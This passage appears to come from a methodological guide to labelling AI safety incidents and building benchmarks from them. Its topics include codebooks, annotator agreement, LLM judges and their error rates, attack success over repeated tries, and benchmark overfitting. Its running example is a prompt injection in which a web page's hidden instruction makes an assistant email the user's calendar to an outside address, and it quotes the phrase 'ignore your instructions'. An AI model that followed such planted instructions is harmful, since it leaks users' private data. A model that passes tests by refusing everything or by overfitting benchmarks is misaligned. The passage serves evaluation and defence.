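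However, the calculation could use only the defects that both inspectors had found. There were 99 and 41 of these, less than a quarter of each total, and they may have been the obvious ones. The researchers simulated how each inspector would have labelled the defects they had missed, and kappa almost never fell below 0.6. But the simulation assumed that inspectors would label those defects much as they had labelled the others, which is uncertain.

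Less experienced people did worse in an earlier experiment by Kennet Henningsson and Claes Wohlin, which Falessi and Cantone describe in *Exploring Feasibility of Software Defects Orthogonal Classification*. Eight people with master's degrees but little practice at classification labelled thirty defects from a repository, and the study found signs that the labels depended on who assigned them. The difference from the German company's results may come from training, familiarity with the program or the choice of defects, but we can't tell which with only three people in one study and eight in the other.

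Falessi and Cantone's own experiment was much larger. After six hours of training, 112 second-year students classified 24 short pieces of code, each with one planted defect and comments showing how to fix it. On average, 69% of the students chose the most popular type for a defect. The figure was 83% for checking defects but only 48% for algorithm defects and 54% for interface defects. Even students who could see the repair often disagreed about what kind of repair it was, and the overall average alone would not have shown that agreement was low for those two types.

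Broad categories are usually easier to agree on. Vetro', Zazworka and colleagues (2012), in *Using the ISO/IEC 9126 product quality model to classify defects*, asked three students and three experienced engineers to label 78 defects from a web application by the quality each one damaged, such as reliability or usability. Agreement was better for the six main qualities than for their 22 subdivisions. By comparison, kappa was 0.70 across several hundred end categories in the study by Iyer and colleagues.

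Merging categories only to raise agreement can make the labels useless, since a scheme with one category would have perfect agreement and provide no information. El Emam and Wieczorek had a better reason to merge "data" and "assignment" defects, because developers had told them the two were hard to tell apart. Combining them raised the lower kappa from 0.66 to 0.73 and left the higher one unchanged. They recommended either merging the pair or writing a clearer definition. For an AI team, the choice depends on whether the two categories lead to different tests.

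### Three causes of disagreement

When two people label a record differently, one of them may have been careless, the codebook may have been unclear, or they may disagree about what is harmful. A low kappa does not distinguish between these causes, but each needs a different response.

*Careless labelling* leaves scattered errors, such as when a tired labeller misses the last page of a transcript or clicks on the wrong line. A team can detect it by mixing in a few records with an obvious answer, or by giving people some of their own records again a few weeks later. Somebody who often contradicts their earlier labels is either rushing or working with rules too vague to follow. The remedy for carelessness is shorter sessions, better software or a different labeller.

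*An unclear codebook* makes labellers disagree mostly over particular pairs of categories, as they did over "data" and "assignment". The calendar leak fits both "prompt injection" and "tool misuse", so two careful labellers could disagree about it in the same way unless the codebook specifies which fact decides the label.

According to Third Bit, a codebook entry should have a name, a definition of one or two sentences, an example that fits and an example that doesn't. For the calendar case, an entry might read:

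- **Name:** Hidden instruction in outside material.
- **Definition:** The system acted on an instruction in material that it read while carrying out a task, and the user did not write that instruction.
- **Fits:** A web page tells an assistant to send out the user's appointments, and it does.
- **Doesn't fit:** The user pastes in a jailbreak copied from a web page. The user chose to send it, so it is a direct instruction.

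The counterexample is often the most useful part, because it marks the boundary.

After a trial run, Vetro' and colleagues added another kind of rule, requiring labellers to rely on evidence in the report and treat anything it left out as missing. Without this rule, a labeller who knows that a product has a weak filter might blame the filter in every report about that product.

Some disagreements between annotators are *real differences over harm*, which remain after everyone has read the same evidence and understood the same rule. Two annotators can agree that a chatbot told a joke about a religion and still disagree about whether it should have. More training may make them agree, but only by teaching them to give the trainer's answer.

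It helps to ask annotators factual questions separately from questions of judgement. Annotators should mostly agree on whether a reply named a religious group, and if they don't, the problem is carelessness or the codebook. They may never agree that closely on whether the reply was offensive, so a team that asks only about offensiveness can't tell whether a low kappa reflects carelessness, a flawed codebook or real differences in judgement.

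### Disagreement over what is harmful

Most datasets have too few ratings per item to show whether a disagreement is noise or a real division of opinion. The *DICES Dataset*, by Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), is an exception. It contains conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe replies. In one part, 123 American raters judged the same 350 conversations. In another, raters in the United States and India gave each of 990 conversations about 60 to 70 ratings. The dataset includes every individual rating, along with the rater's gender, age group and ethnicity.

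Collecting many ratings makes the majority label more stable. Suppose that 40% of people would call a certain reply unsafe. A team that asks three people at random and takes the majority view will label it unsafe 35% of the time. With 123 raters, that falls to about 1%. But the label "safe" does not show that 40% of people would disagree with it.

Newer work suggests that such divisions partly follow social groups, but not in one fixed pattern. *Insights on Disagreement Patterns in Multimodal Safety Perception across Diverse Rater Groups* (Rastogi et al., 2024) collected ratings of about 1,000 AI-generated images from 630 people, balanced across 30 combinations of age, gender and ethnicity. Groups differed in how severe they thought the harm was. These differences varied with the type of harm and didn't match the patterns that earlier studies had found for text. The diverse raters also differed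 substantially from experts trained on a written safety policy. A team therefore can't correct its labels with a standard adjustment for who its labellers were.

These findings are the main reason to keep every rating. If the few raters who belong to a group object strongly to a reply about that group, a majority vote among all raters will usually erase their objection. Separate ratings also let later users apply a different rule, such as calling a reply unsafe if a quarter of raters do, which they couldn't do with only a single label.

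There are also good arguments for a single adjudicated label, meaning a final decision made after somebody has examined the disagreement. A developer who asks whether a reply broke the company's policy wants an answer, and a vote among people who have never read the policy won't provide one. Adjudication removes plain mistakes, such as a rater overlooking a paragraph with instructions for a weapon, which would otherwise be recorded as a minority perspective. Collecting many ratings per record is slow. At four minutes per rating, 123 ratings for each of 1,000 records would take 8,200 hours.

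Much of this dispute disappears if the team says what the label is about. One adjudicated answer makes sense for "what did the system do?" and "did that break the policy of 1 February?", with the original labels kept as evidence of how hard the question was. The spread of ratings is itself the result for "is this offensive?", and any single label should be only a summary, recorded with the rule used to derive it. A small team can't afford 123 raters, but it can recruit several people from the groups that a disputed category concerns and mark the record as contested rather than treat a vote among three colleagues as final.

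### Labelling by language models

Language models already do much of the labelling. Both Iyer and colleagues and Popchanovska and colleagues used them to process collections too big to read by hand. One person spending four minutes on each of a thousand records would need about 67 hours, and would have to start again if the codebook changed, while a model can relabel the whole corpus overnight.

In both studies, a model had to find the attacks in a paper, or the responses to an incident in a news article, before they could be classified. Iyer and colleagues tested this step on a sample. All 76 attacks the model extracted were real, but it missed nine others, mostly lesser-known ones. Reviewing only the finished labels would not reveal such gaps, so a team should also read some of the reports in which the model found nothing.

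A model can have high overall accuracy and still be useless at labelling a rare category. If 2% of records involve voice cloning, a model that never uses that label is still right about voice cloning 98% of the time. A random sample of 100 records would contain about two cases, so the team needs to search for more.

Giving the model the codebook seems an obvious way to improve its labelling, and teams can test whether it does. Giarrusso and colleagues collected 1,364 conversations, mostly in Italian, from 48 students who attacked a language model. They labelled the conversations by hand, using a taxonomy with seven families of jailbreak, and then compared how well GPT-5 detected attacks with and without the taxonomy in its instructions. Other teams can copy this design, since it changes only the instructions and compares both sets of results with human labels. However, the people who wrote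 the taxonomy also applied it, so a good result shows that the model's output matches their reading of the categories, which outsiders may not share.

Some teams skip the human labels and have a second model repeat the labelling. This measures consistency, but both models can make the same mistakes. For example, in 100 records of attacks containing the words "ignore your instructions", the tester might have typed the words in 70 and a web page might have contained them in the other 30. Two models recognise the phrase and label all 70 typed attacks correctly, but both also label the same 25 web-page attacks as typed. The models agree on every record, so kappa is 1.00, but their accuracy is 75% and they miss five-sixths of the web-page attacks.

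Two models are more likely than two people to share a misconception, since companies train models on similar material and sometimes on each other's output. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Unrelated mistakes on a question with three wrong options would match a third of the time. More accurate models had especially similar errors, even when they came from different companies. Using the two best models to check each other may therefore make the labels seem more reliable than they are.

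Disagreement between models helps identify records worth checking by hand, because at least one model must be wrong wherever they differ, assuming that only one answer is allowed. When a second model relabelled 200 of Iyer and colleagues' attacks, it chose the same aim as the first for 94.5% but the same cell of the grid for only 80.5%, mostly because the two disagreed about the technique. A few of the records on which the models agree need checking too, because both models can make the same error.

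The human checkers should label their sample before they see the model's answer. A person who is shown "obfuscation" and asked whether it is correct may accept it because it is defensible, even though they would have chosen "persuasion" on their own. Approval of this kind measures whether the labels are plausible. (Models that judge whether an output is a failure at all raise further problems, which belong with the design of benchmark tests.)

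### A labelling procedure

The steps below assume a corpus of 1,000 records and two trained labellers. The sample sizes are only a starting point.

1. **Run a pilot.** Both people label the same 50 records without talking to each other, and note how confident they are in each label. The records should include awkward ones, such as attacks in several stages and reports with missing evidence. In Vetro' and colleagues' study, labellers rated their confidence from 1 to 3. Low confidence on both sides points to a weak rule or a thin report, even if the labels happen to match.

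2. **Revise the codebook.** The labellers go through every disagreement and sort it by cause. Vetro' and colleagues had a moderator ask each person why they had chosen a label, whether they could accept the other person's as well, and which they would keep. Each disagreement caused by an unclear rule should lead to a new rule or example. The team then tries the new version on fresh records, because people who have just discussed 50 records will naturally agree about those. If agreement on the new ones is still poor, another round is cheaper than relabelling the corpus later.

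3. **Label a sample twice, independently.** Two hundred records would add about 13 hours at Herzig's pace, though long agent transcripts will take more. The sample should come from the whole corpus. Just rechecked only the reports that Herzig had reclassified, so any misfiled report that Herzig had accepted stayed hidden, and the researchers rightly call their error rates a lower bound. The team should add extra records from rare categories and report them separately, since they would distort the overall figures. If a model labels the rest of the corpus, the same sample can test the model.

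4. **Adjudicate.** A third person, or the two labellers together, decides each disputed label and writes down the reason. Where the dispute is about values, they mark the record as contested and keep the competing labels. Agreement has to be calculated from the labels as they stood before this meeting. Otherwise it will always be perfect.

5. **Report agreement for each category.** For every category, the team gives the number of records that both labellers put there and the number that only one did, along with kappa and the raw agreement. In the corpus with few privacy failures, those numbers would be 2 and 20, which tells a reader more than any single coefficient. If a category does this badly, the team should repair it or warn people not to count it.

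6. **Publish the individual labels.** Each one needs a code for the labeller, the version of the codebook and the adjudicated result beside it. Labels from models should also name the model and include the prompt. Labellers' personal details need more care, because a combination of age, ethnicity and workplace can identify somebody in a team of six. Anthropic's researchers labelled the techniques in some of their red-team attacks but, as Giarrusso and colleagues note, did not release those labels, so anyone who wants to study techniques in that collection has to start the labelling again.

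## Turning records into benchmark tests

A record shows that one system failed in one situation. To find out whether another system or the next version fails in the same way, a team has to recreate the situation and decide beforehand which outcomes count as failures.

### The parts of a test

A usable test specifies an input, a system set-up, the number of permitted attempts, a scoring rule and a *harmless counterpart*, which is a similar task that the system should perform. The table shows such a test based on the calendar leak.

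| Part | Calendar test | Mistake to avoid |
|---|---|---|
| Input | The request to summarise a page, and a saved copy of the page with its hidden instruction | Linking to the live page, which its owner can change |
| System set-up | A named version of the assistant with web, calendar and email access, and a test account with invented appointments, all reset before each run | Leaving calendar access off, so that the assistant cannot fail |
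| Permitted attempts | 50 separate runs with one request each and no follow-up messages | Stopping at the first failure |
| Scoring rule | The assistant fails if it sends any appointment to the address in the hidden instruction | Trusting the assistant's own account of what it did |
| Harmless counterpart | The user asks the assistant to email the same appointments to a colleague, and it does | Leaving this part out |

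The address in the hidden instruction should appear nowhere else in the test, so that any message the assistant sends there shows that it followed the instruction. A program can find these messages in the log of outgoing messages and search them for an invented appointment with an unusual name. A search for exact words would miss a paraphrased appointment, so a person should read any message to that address in which the program found no match.

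If a filter blocks the outgoing message, the log should record that too. The system as a whole kept the calendar private, but the model still followed the page's instructions, and another company might use the same model without the filter.

If a test has no harmless counterpart, an assistant that refuses to open web pages or send email would get a perfect score. To avoid this, the Safety Index in Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) combines the share of harmful requests that a model refuses with the share of harmless ones that it answers, and gives refusals more weight. For now, the index leaves out data privacy because the right response depends so much on context. A test like the calendar one can include privacy because it specifies the context, in which the user asked for a summary and nobody entitled to the appointments asked for them.

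Publishing the two rates separately is also safer. Suppose one assistant leaks the calendar in 7 of 50 runs and completes the harmless task in 49, while another never leaks but completes the harmless task in only 5. Which is better depends on what the buyer wants an assistant for, and publishing only a single score would make that choice for the buyer without disclosing it.

Harmless counterparts are especially important in cybersecurity, where defenders and attackers need much of the same knowledge. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) describes how the testing company Scale writes each topic in four versions and checks that the model becomes more cautious as the risk rises. Graders rate the request before they read the reply, because a dangerous reply can make an innocent question look malicious. They then rate the reply by what the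 user would still have to do to cause harm. A working program is therefore rated as more dangerous than an explanation of an attack, because the user only has to choose a target and doesn't have to write the program first.

### What independent tests revealed about program repair

Software engineering research on *automated program repair* provides good evidence of how misleading a test can be. A repair tool edits a faulty program until the program passes all the supplied tests. For years, researchers mostly counted a bug as repaired once the program passed, so they used the same tests to produce the repair and to judge it.

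*Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?* (Smith, Barr and colleagues, 2015) evaluated two program-repair tools with tests the tools had not been given. The researchers collected 998 faulty versions of six short programs that students had written as homework. For each program, the instructor had written one set of tests from the assignment, and the researchers produced a second set, mostly with software that generates tests to exercise every branch of a correct solution. They gave the tools the instructor's tests, then ran the finished repairs, or *patches*, on the second set. Every patch passed all the instructor's tests, but the median patch from each tool passed only 75% of the second set. The means were 68.7% and 72.1%. The students' own repairs also fitted the known tests too closely, and the tools did no worse.

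The homework programs were only about 13 to 24 lines long, which leaves the study open to criticism. *Quality of Automated Program Repair on Real-World Defects* (Motwani, Soto and colleagues, 2020) therefore repeated the exercise with four tools on 357 real bugs from Defects4J. At least one tool produced a patch for 106 of them, and the researchers could generate good independent tests for 71 of those. Depending on the tool, between 13.8% and 46.1% of the patches passed all the independent tests.

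The average patch in that study passed about 96% of the independent tests, less than the 98.3% that the faulty programs passed before they were patched. Many patches broke something that used to work. A high pass rate can mislead an AI team in the same way if the team hasn't run the same tests, including harmless ones, on the assistant before repairing it.

In an earlier experiment on Defects4J, researchers checked patches by reading them instead of running more tests. *Automatic Repair of Real Bugs in Java* (Martinez, Durieux and colleagues, 2016) reports that three tools produced patches that passed the supplied tests for 47 of 224 bugs, but the researchers judged only 9 bugs to be correctly repaired. Of the 84 patches, 11 were correct, 61 were wrong, and 12 needed expertise that the researchers lacked. One of the tools, jKali, can only delete or skip code. All three tools found a passing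 patch for 12 bugs, so for those bugs the tests accepted a program with part of its function removed. A model can pass a safety test in much the same way, by refusing every request.

These studies suggest a precaution for the calendar test that takes little work. Someone who has not seen the scoring rule reads the full logs of a few dozen runs and decides whether the assistant leaked anything in each. If this person finds a leak that the scoring program missed, perhaps because the assistant put the appointments in a web address instead of an email, the rule needs to be fixed before anyone uses it to compare systems.

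### How often automated judges are wrong

A program can check where an email went, but it can't easily tell whether a page of chemistry would help a poisoner, so researchers usually give that decision to another model. This judge has to recognise empty jailbreaks, in which the tested model stops refusing but says nothing useful to a criminal. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) use the term in the title of their paper on StrongREJECT, a benchmark with its own judge.

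*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) shows how much such a judge can disagree with people. The researchers attacked four open-weight models and had people rate 6,642 replies that a version of the StrongREJECT judge had flagged as harmful. The paper's counts and percentages for the result contradict each other, but the counts fit its statement that the mildest ratings were the most common. By those counts, people considered 1,437 of the replies harmful, or about 22%. The share was this low even though people counted a reply as harmful if the model was trying to comply, including when its instructions wouldn't have worked.

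Four other judges then rated a balanced selection of the same replies, and on average did only slightly better than chance. The selection contained only replies to attacks that one judge had already rated successful, rightly or wrongly, and it excluded plain refusals, which are easy to classify. The result is good evidence that judges do badly on difficult replies to attacks, but their accuracy over all replies would be higher.

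Judges also disagree. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) compared a classifier trained for the task with three general chat models on 596 replies that people had labelled. The classifier caught 97.4% of the harmful replies, and 83.5% of those it flagged were harmful. The chat models' flags were correct about 81% to 94% of the time, but they caught from 6% to 65% of the harmful replies. For every 100 harmful replies, these figures imply that the classifier would report about 117 failures and the least sensitive chat model six or seven, so a reader who saw only the two attack success rates might think they described different systems.

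Judges don't always err in the same direction. In *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), people labelled 600 replies to check an automated evaluator. It wrongly flagged 2.3% of the replies that were not jailbreaks but missed 23.6% of those that were. These figures may slightly understate the evaluator's errors, because the researchers rechecked only the replies on which the evaluator and the people disagreed, so any mistakes that both made went uncorrected.

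### Correcting a rate for judge error

If a team knows how often its judge makes each kind of mistake, it can estimate the true failure rate from the observed one. *Sensitivity* is the share of real failures that the judge flags, and *specificity* is the share of acceptable outputs that it correctly leaves alone. The correction is:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

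Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this formula in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) adapted it to AI judges and added a confidence interval.

If a judge with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95 flags 10% of a system's outputs, the true failure rate is (0.10 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.05 / 0.85, or 5.9%. Of 1,000 outputs, about 59 are real failures, and the judge catches 53 of them. It also flags 5% of the 941 acceptable outputs, which adds 47 false alarms, for a total of 100 flags. Almost half of the reported failures are therefore mistakes by the judge, even with a specificity of 95%.

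The correction can also raise a rate. With the overall error rates from *AI Security Leaderboard*, an observed rate of 10% becomes 10.4%, because the false alarms and missed jailbreaks nearly cancel out. An observed rate of 30% becomes 37.4%, because there are more real jailbreaks to miss and fewer harmless replies to flag. Uncorrected rates can therefore understate the gap between a weak system and a strong one.

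*A Coin Flip for Safety* uses a simpler correction that multiplies the observed rate by the judge's *precision*, the share of flagged outputs that are real failures. This needs no labels for the outputs the judge passed, but it ignores any failures among them. Precision also changes with the mix of outputs. In the example above it is 53%, but the same judge would have a precision of 95% on a validation set in which half the outputs were failures. Using the precision from that set would lower the observed 10% only to 9.5%.

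### When the correction is unreliable

The formula divides by sensitivity + specificity − 1. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that when this number is close to zero, the correction becomes unstable and the interval can widen sharply. If a judge catches 6% of failures and has a specificity of 0.99, the denominator is 0.05, so an error of one percentage point in the observed rate becomes an error of 20 points in the corrected one. If sensitivity and specificity add up to 1 or less, the judge is no better than guessing and the correction is meaningless.

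Rates close to zero are hard to measure even with a good judge. If the judge in the worked example flagged only 3% of outputs, the formula would estimate the true rate at −2.4%. This usually means that specificity is a little higher than the team thought, or that the sample happened to contain few false alarms. At that level, the test can't distinguish a very safe system from a perfect one. In the cyber tests that Oathout and colleagues describe, a judge model found that the two best models violated the rules on under 1% of 1,849 prompts. That is at most 18 prompts, and a judge with a specificity of 0.99 would wrongly flag about that many even if no reply broke the rules. People can read 18 replies in an afternoon, which is better than correcting the rate with a formula.

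A report of no failures is harder to check. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of agents that handle transactions, points out that when a judge flags nothing, only human checks of the outputs it passed can show how many failures it missed. The study estimated the judge's sensitivity at about 0.2, but this was the share of failure *patterns* the judge had detected, and the correction formula needs the share of individual failures. The study therefore presents its corrected figures only as an illustration.

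Sensitivity and specificity are themselves estimates, and a team needs many human labels to estimate them precisely. Suppose the observed 10% comes from 1,000 outputs, and the judge was tested on 100 human-labelled failures and 100 human-labelled non-failures. Lee and colleagues' method gives a 95% interval for the true rate of 0% to 10.4%, so the corrected 5.9% is barely informative. Labelling another 900 non-failures would narrow the interval to between 3.3% and 8.8%, if specificity stayed at 0.95. Labelling another 900 failures would hardly change it, because when most outputs are acceptable, most of the uncertainty comes from the false-alarm rate. Lee and colleagues suggest labelling a small pilot set first and using the results to decide how to split the remaining labels between failures and non-failures. They also assume that the human labels are correct, so a team should first check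 how well its labellers agree, for instance with kappa.

The most serious problem is that a judge's error rates vary from one kind of output to another. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) measured a judge's error rates on 164 pairs of comments about scientific papers and used them to correct the judge's verdicts on 65,704 pairs. This correction assumes the same error rates throughout, as the paper acknowledges, and that assumption is often false for attacks on AI systems. The evaluator in *AI Security Leaderboard* missed 33% of the jailbreaks in biology but only 11.4% in cybersecurity. If it reported a 20% success rate and had a specificity of 0.977 in both areas, the corrected rates would be 27.4% for biology and 20.5% for cybersecurity.

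The correction doesn't require the labelled sample to contain the same share of failures as the benchmark, which Lee and colleagues count as an advantage over newer methods. But the judge must make mistakes at the same rates in both. The safest course is to draw the labelled sample from the benchmark's own outputs, including some from every system and main type of attack. If the judge's error rates clearly differ between these groups, each group needs its own correction. If there are too few labels for that, the team can publish the uncorrected failure rates with the judge's known errors and avoid ranking systems whose rates are close.

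### Success rates over several attempts

Attack success rates can rise steeply with the number of tries. If each try has an independent chance *p* of success, the chance of at least one success in *k* tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ. With a 5% chance per try, this is 64% over 20 tries. One paper could therefore report 5% and another 64% for the same attack on the same system.

The formula can't convert published rates to a common number of tries when those rates are averages over many test items, because the result depends on how the failures are spread across the items. All three benchmarks below have a 5% success rate on a single try.

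| How the items behave | Success on one try | At least one success in 20 tries |
|---|---|---|
| Every item works 5% of the time | 5% | 64% |
| One item in ten works half the time, and the rest never work | 5% | 10% |
| One item in twenty always works, and the rest never work | 5% | 5% |

To compare two systems, a benchmark must give them the same number of tries on the same items. If the published results include the number of tries and successes for every item, readers can also calculate the success rate for any smaller number of tries. The rules for a try must match too, because twenty identical requests in fresh conversations are a different test from twenty messages by a person who reads each refusal and adapts.

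Judge errors also accumulate over repeated tries. A judge with a specificity of 0.95 that reads 20 harmless replies has a 64% chance (1 − 0.95^20) of flagging at least one, so a system that never failed would appear to fail on about 64% of items. *A Coin Flip for Safety* identifies this weakness in Best-of-N, an attack that makes random small changes to a prompt and keeps the reply that looks most harmful. The researchers gave the attack up to 10,000 tries per request. If all 10,000 replies were harmless, even a judge that raised one false alarm in 10,000 would have a 63% chance of flagging at least one. The paper recommends collecting several flagged replies for each request rather than one. Having a person read the flagged replies would also help, and takes little time because there are only a few for each item.

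### Tests selected because a model failed them

Red-team records are a biased source of tests, since most exist only because some system failed. Suppose a team tries 1,000 prompts on a model, and each prompt has a 10% chance of causing a failure on any run. One run produces about 100 failures, and the team keeps those prompts as its benchmark. When it runs them again, only about 10 fail. If the second run used a new version of the model, the team might announce that failures had fallen by 90%, although the new version was no better. Statisticians call this *regression to the mean*.

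Real prompts differ in how often they cause failures, so the fall is usually smaller. If 50 of the 1,000 prompts always failed and the other 950 failed 5% of the time, the first run would again produce about 100 failures, but about 52 of those prompts would fail on the second run. Repeated runs can separate the two groups. The team should therefore rerun its selected prompts on the original model and use only the new results as the baseline. For the same reason, the 50 runs exclude the one in which the tester first noticed the calendar leak.

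A second bias comes from the choice of model, and fresh runs can't remove it. Suppose two models each have 50 prompts that always defeat them but never defeat the other. A benchmark built from the first model's failures would give that model a failure rate of 100% and the other 0%, however often it was rerun. The 95 attacks that Gray Swan released from its contest on hidden instructions have this problem, because all of them had worked on Qwen. They can show whether another model shares Qwen's weaknesses, but they can't fairly rank Qwen against other models. A fairer benchmark would include similar numbers of successful attacks on each of several models, along with some attacks that had failed on all of them.

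Benchmark designers sometimes deliberately choose questions that models fail, because questions that every model answers correctly can't distinguish between models. For Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard academic questions, the organisers tried every question on leading models and rejected those that a model could answer. The University of Sydney (2026) attributes the first scores being so much lower than on other benchmarks to this filtering. Those scores were a poor guide to how models would do on expert questions in general.

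*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to easy questions. Google researchers wrote simple problems about text and images, such as listing the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. They kept a question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries. The benchmark has 544 prompts in 136 families of four closely related variants. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, reports that 432 of the prompts are private, partly to limit contamination.

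The five best of the 18 models tested gave the right answer 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. They scored 100% under the most lenient rule, which gave credit for a success within four tries. The strictest rule required a model to answer consistently across repeated runs and all the variants in a family. The same five averaged 85.8% under that rule, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. Across all 18 models, the gap between the lenient and strict scores ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

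Part of this gap follows from the stricter rule itself, since a model with an independent 97% chance of being right each time would get four answers in a row right only 89% of the time (0.97⁴). The strict score is still more useful to anyone who wants an agent to do a routine job daily without supervision. In safety tests, the lenient score is the alarming one, because an attacker needs to succeed only once.

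The selection rule also affects how to read the scores. Five models with four tries each made 20 attempts at each question. If each attempt had an independent 97% chance of being correct, at least one would be wrong 46% of the time, so the filter would have let in many questions that are only slightly difficult. The benchmark can't show how often models fail on easy questions in general, because the researchers discarded those that all five models answered correctly every time. The high single-try scores in November may reflect better models, or questions that the original models missed by bad luck during selection in May and June. Running the final questions again on the same versions of the original five models would help separate these explanations.

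## Detecting and limiting overfitting to the benchmark

A benchmark that starts as a fair test can become misleading if developers train on its items, adjust their systems until the score improves, or publish only the version that did best. *Benchmark overfitting* means a system does better on a much-used benchmark than on comparable new cases. Program repair is a good field for measuring it because, for years, most researchers there tested their tools on the same collection of bugs.

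### Repair tools on familiar and unfamiliar bugs

Durieux et al. (2019), in *Empirical Review of Java Program Repair Tools*, reviewed 24 repair tools and found that researchers had tested 22 of them on Defects4J, a benchmark of Java bugs. To see whether the results held elsewhere, they ran 11 of the tools on Defects4J and four other benchmarks. They left out the other 13, mostly because the software was not public, no longer worked or needed extra information. Two of the 13 could run only on Defects4J, which suggests that some designers had built their tools closely around it.

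Each tool had two hours per bug, and the 23,551 attempts used more than 314 days of computing time. In the table, a bug counts as patched if at least one tool produced a program that passed the supplied tests, even if the repair was wrong.

| Collection | Bugs | Patched by at least one tool | Attempts that crashed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defects4J | 395 | 187 (47%) | 21% |
| QuixBugs | 40 | 12 (30%) | 4% |
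| IntroClassJava | 297 | 62 (21%) | 1% |
| Bugs.jar | 1,158 | 173 (15%) | 65% |
| Bears | 251 | 25 (10%) | 53% |
| All five | 2,141 | 459 (21%) | 45% |

The overall figure of 21% includes Defects4J. On the other four collections, the tools patched 272 of 1,746 bugs, or about 16%, so their success rate on the familiar Defects4J bugs was three times as high.

Each of the 11 tools did significantly better on Defects4J than on the other four collections combined, and Durieux and Martinez conclude that all 11 overfit Defects4J. Combining the four collections hides some exceptions. The tool jMutRepair patched 5% of the bugs in Defects4J but 8% of those in IntroClassJava, and Cardumen did slightly better on Bears than on Defects4J. Two-thirds of the bugs in the four collections come from Bugs.jar, where most attempts crashed.

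Durieux and Martinez define a tool as overfitting a benchmark if it does significantly better on that benchmark than on others. This definition also has a problem, because it would count every tool as overfitting a benchmark with easy bugs, even if the tool's designer didn't know the benchmark existed.

### Are the Defects4J bugs easier?

Durieux and Martinez offer three explanations for the gap, but their experiment can't distinguish between them. Designers may have debugged their tools on Defects4J, so the tools run more smoothly there. The benchmark's creators may have accidentally helped the tools when they separated each repair from unrelated changes. In one case, the faulty version already contains a new method with part of the logic needed for the repair. Or Defects4J may have more bugs of the kinds these tools can fix.

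They find the first explanation the most plausible because the quality of the software clearly matters. Kali-A and jKali, two tools based on the same repair method, patched 118 and 52 bugs respectively.

The crash figures allow a rough check of this. Counting each tool's attempt at each bug separately, 12.7% of attempts on Defects4J produced a patch, compared with 2.4% on Bugs.jar, a ratio of about five. Without the crashed attempts, the shares are 16.0% and 6.8%, a ratio of 2.4. Crashes seem to account for a large part of the gap, assuming that the crashed attempts would otherwise have succeeded as often as the rest, but they can't account for all of it. The tools also did worse on QuixBugs and IntroClassJava than on Defects4J, even though crashes were rare there, but those programs are tiny and offer little existing code to reuse in a repair.

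Fernanda Madeiral Delfim, a co-author of the experiment, found some support for the third explanation in a doctoral thesis, *On Benchmarks of Bugs for Studies in Automatic Program Repair* (2019). Delfim compared the developers' own repairs in three of the collections and found that those in Defects4J were smaller and less spread out than those in Bears and Bugs.jar. This makes the Defects4J bugs easier to repair, because most of the tools can't fix a bug that needs changes in several places. Defects4J also had no bugs from programs built as several separate modules. Delfim reports overfitting too, but the counts for each tool match those of Durieux and Martinez, so the thesis isn't independent confirmation.

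*Benchmarking Automated Program Repair* (Ouyang, Yang and Zhang, 2024) later made a fairer comparison. It tested 12 repair techniques on 140 bugs, 76 from projects in an older edition of Defects4J and 64 from projects added later. All the bugs needed a change to only one line, and the researchers told each tool where the fault was, which removes much of the difference in difficulty that Delfim found. They also checked by hand whether each repair was correct.

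Nine of the 12 techniques did worse on the newer bugs by both of the study's measures, the share of patches that were correct and the share of bugs correctly repaired. Two of them, Recoder and TBar, each repaired 42% of the older bugs and 12.5% of the newer ones. Ouyang and colleagues emphasise AlphaRepair as an exception, which uses a pretrained language model and fell only from 38% to 33%.

That smaller fall is weaker evidence than it looks. With so few bugs, a 95% interval for the change runs from a 21-point fall to an 11-point rise. Both sets of bugs were also public, so both could have been in a language model's training data. Comparing old and new items can detect contamination only if the new items were not in that data.

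Ouyang and colleagues also made 1,700 artificial bugs by altering working code, for example by turning a plus sign into a minus. AlphaRepair exactly reversed 70% of these and TBar 22%. On the 140 real bugs, the corresponding figures were 34% and 26%. New items can thus favour one system over another for reasons unrelated to overfitting. A third technique, SelfAPR, reversed 68% of the artificial bugs, but its designers had trained it on bugs made by altering working code, so the test bugs may have resembled its training data.

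### How SWE-bench Verified lost its value

SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding benchmark for language models, went out of favour in about 18 months. It has 500 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. In each task, a model receives a program as it was before a repair, along with the original complaint, and has to change the code. The model doesn't see the tests, some of which check the repair while others check that everything else still works. OpenAI published the benchmark in August 2024. To build it, engineers reviewed 1,699 tasks from an earlier collection, with three people reading each task, and removed those with unclear descriptions or unfair tests.

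OpenAI later stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that one of its models had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks. Most often, the tests required a detail that the description didn't mention. In one task, the tests used a new function by name, so a correct fix that gave the function a different name would fail. Other tests checked for functions that weren't in the description.

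The audit found about 82 faulty tasks, which make up 16.4% of the whole benchmark. The true share could be higher, since the audit did not cover the other 362 tasks. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, had earlier put the error rate at 5% to 10% on its review page, *SWE-bench Verified*.

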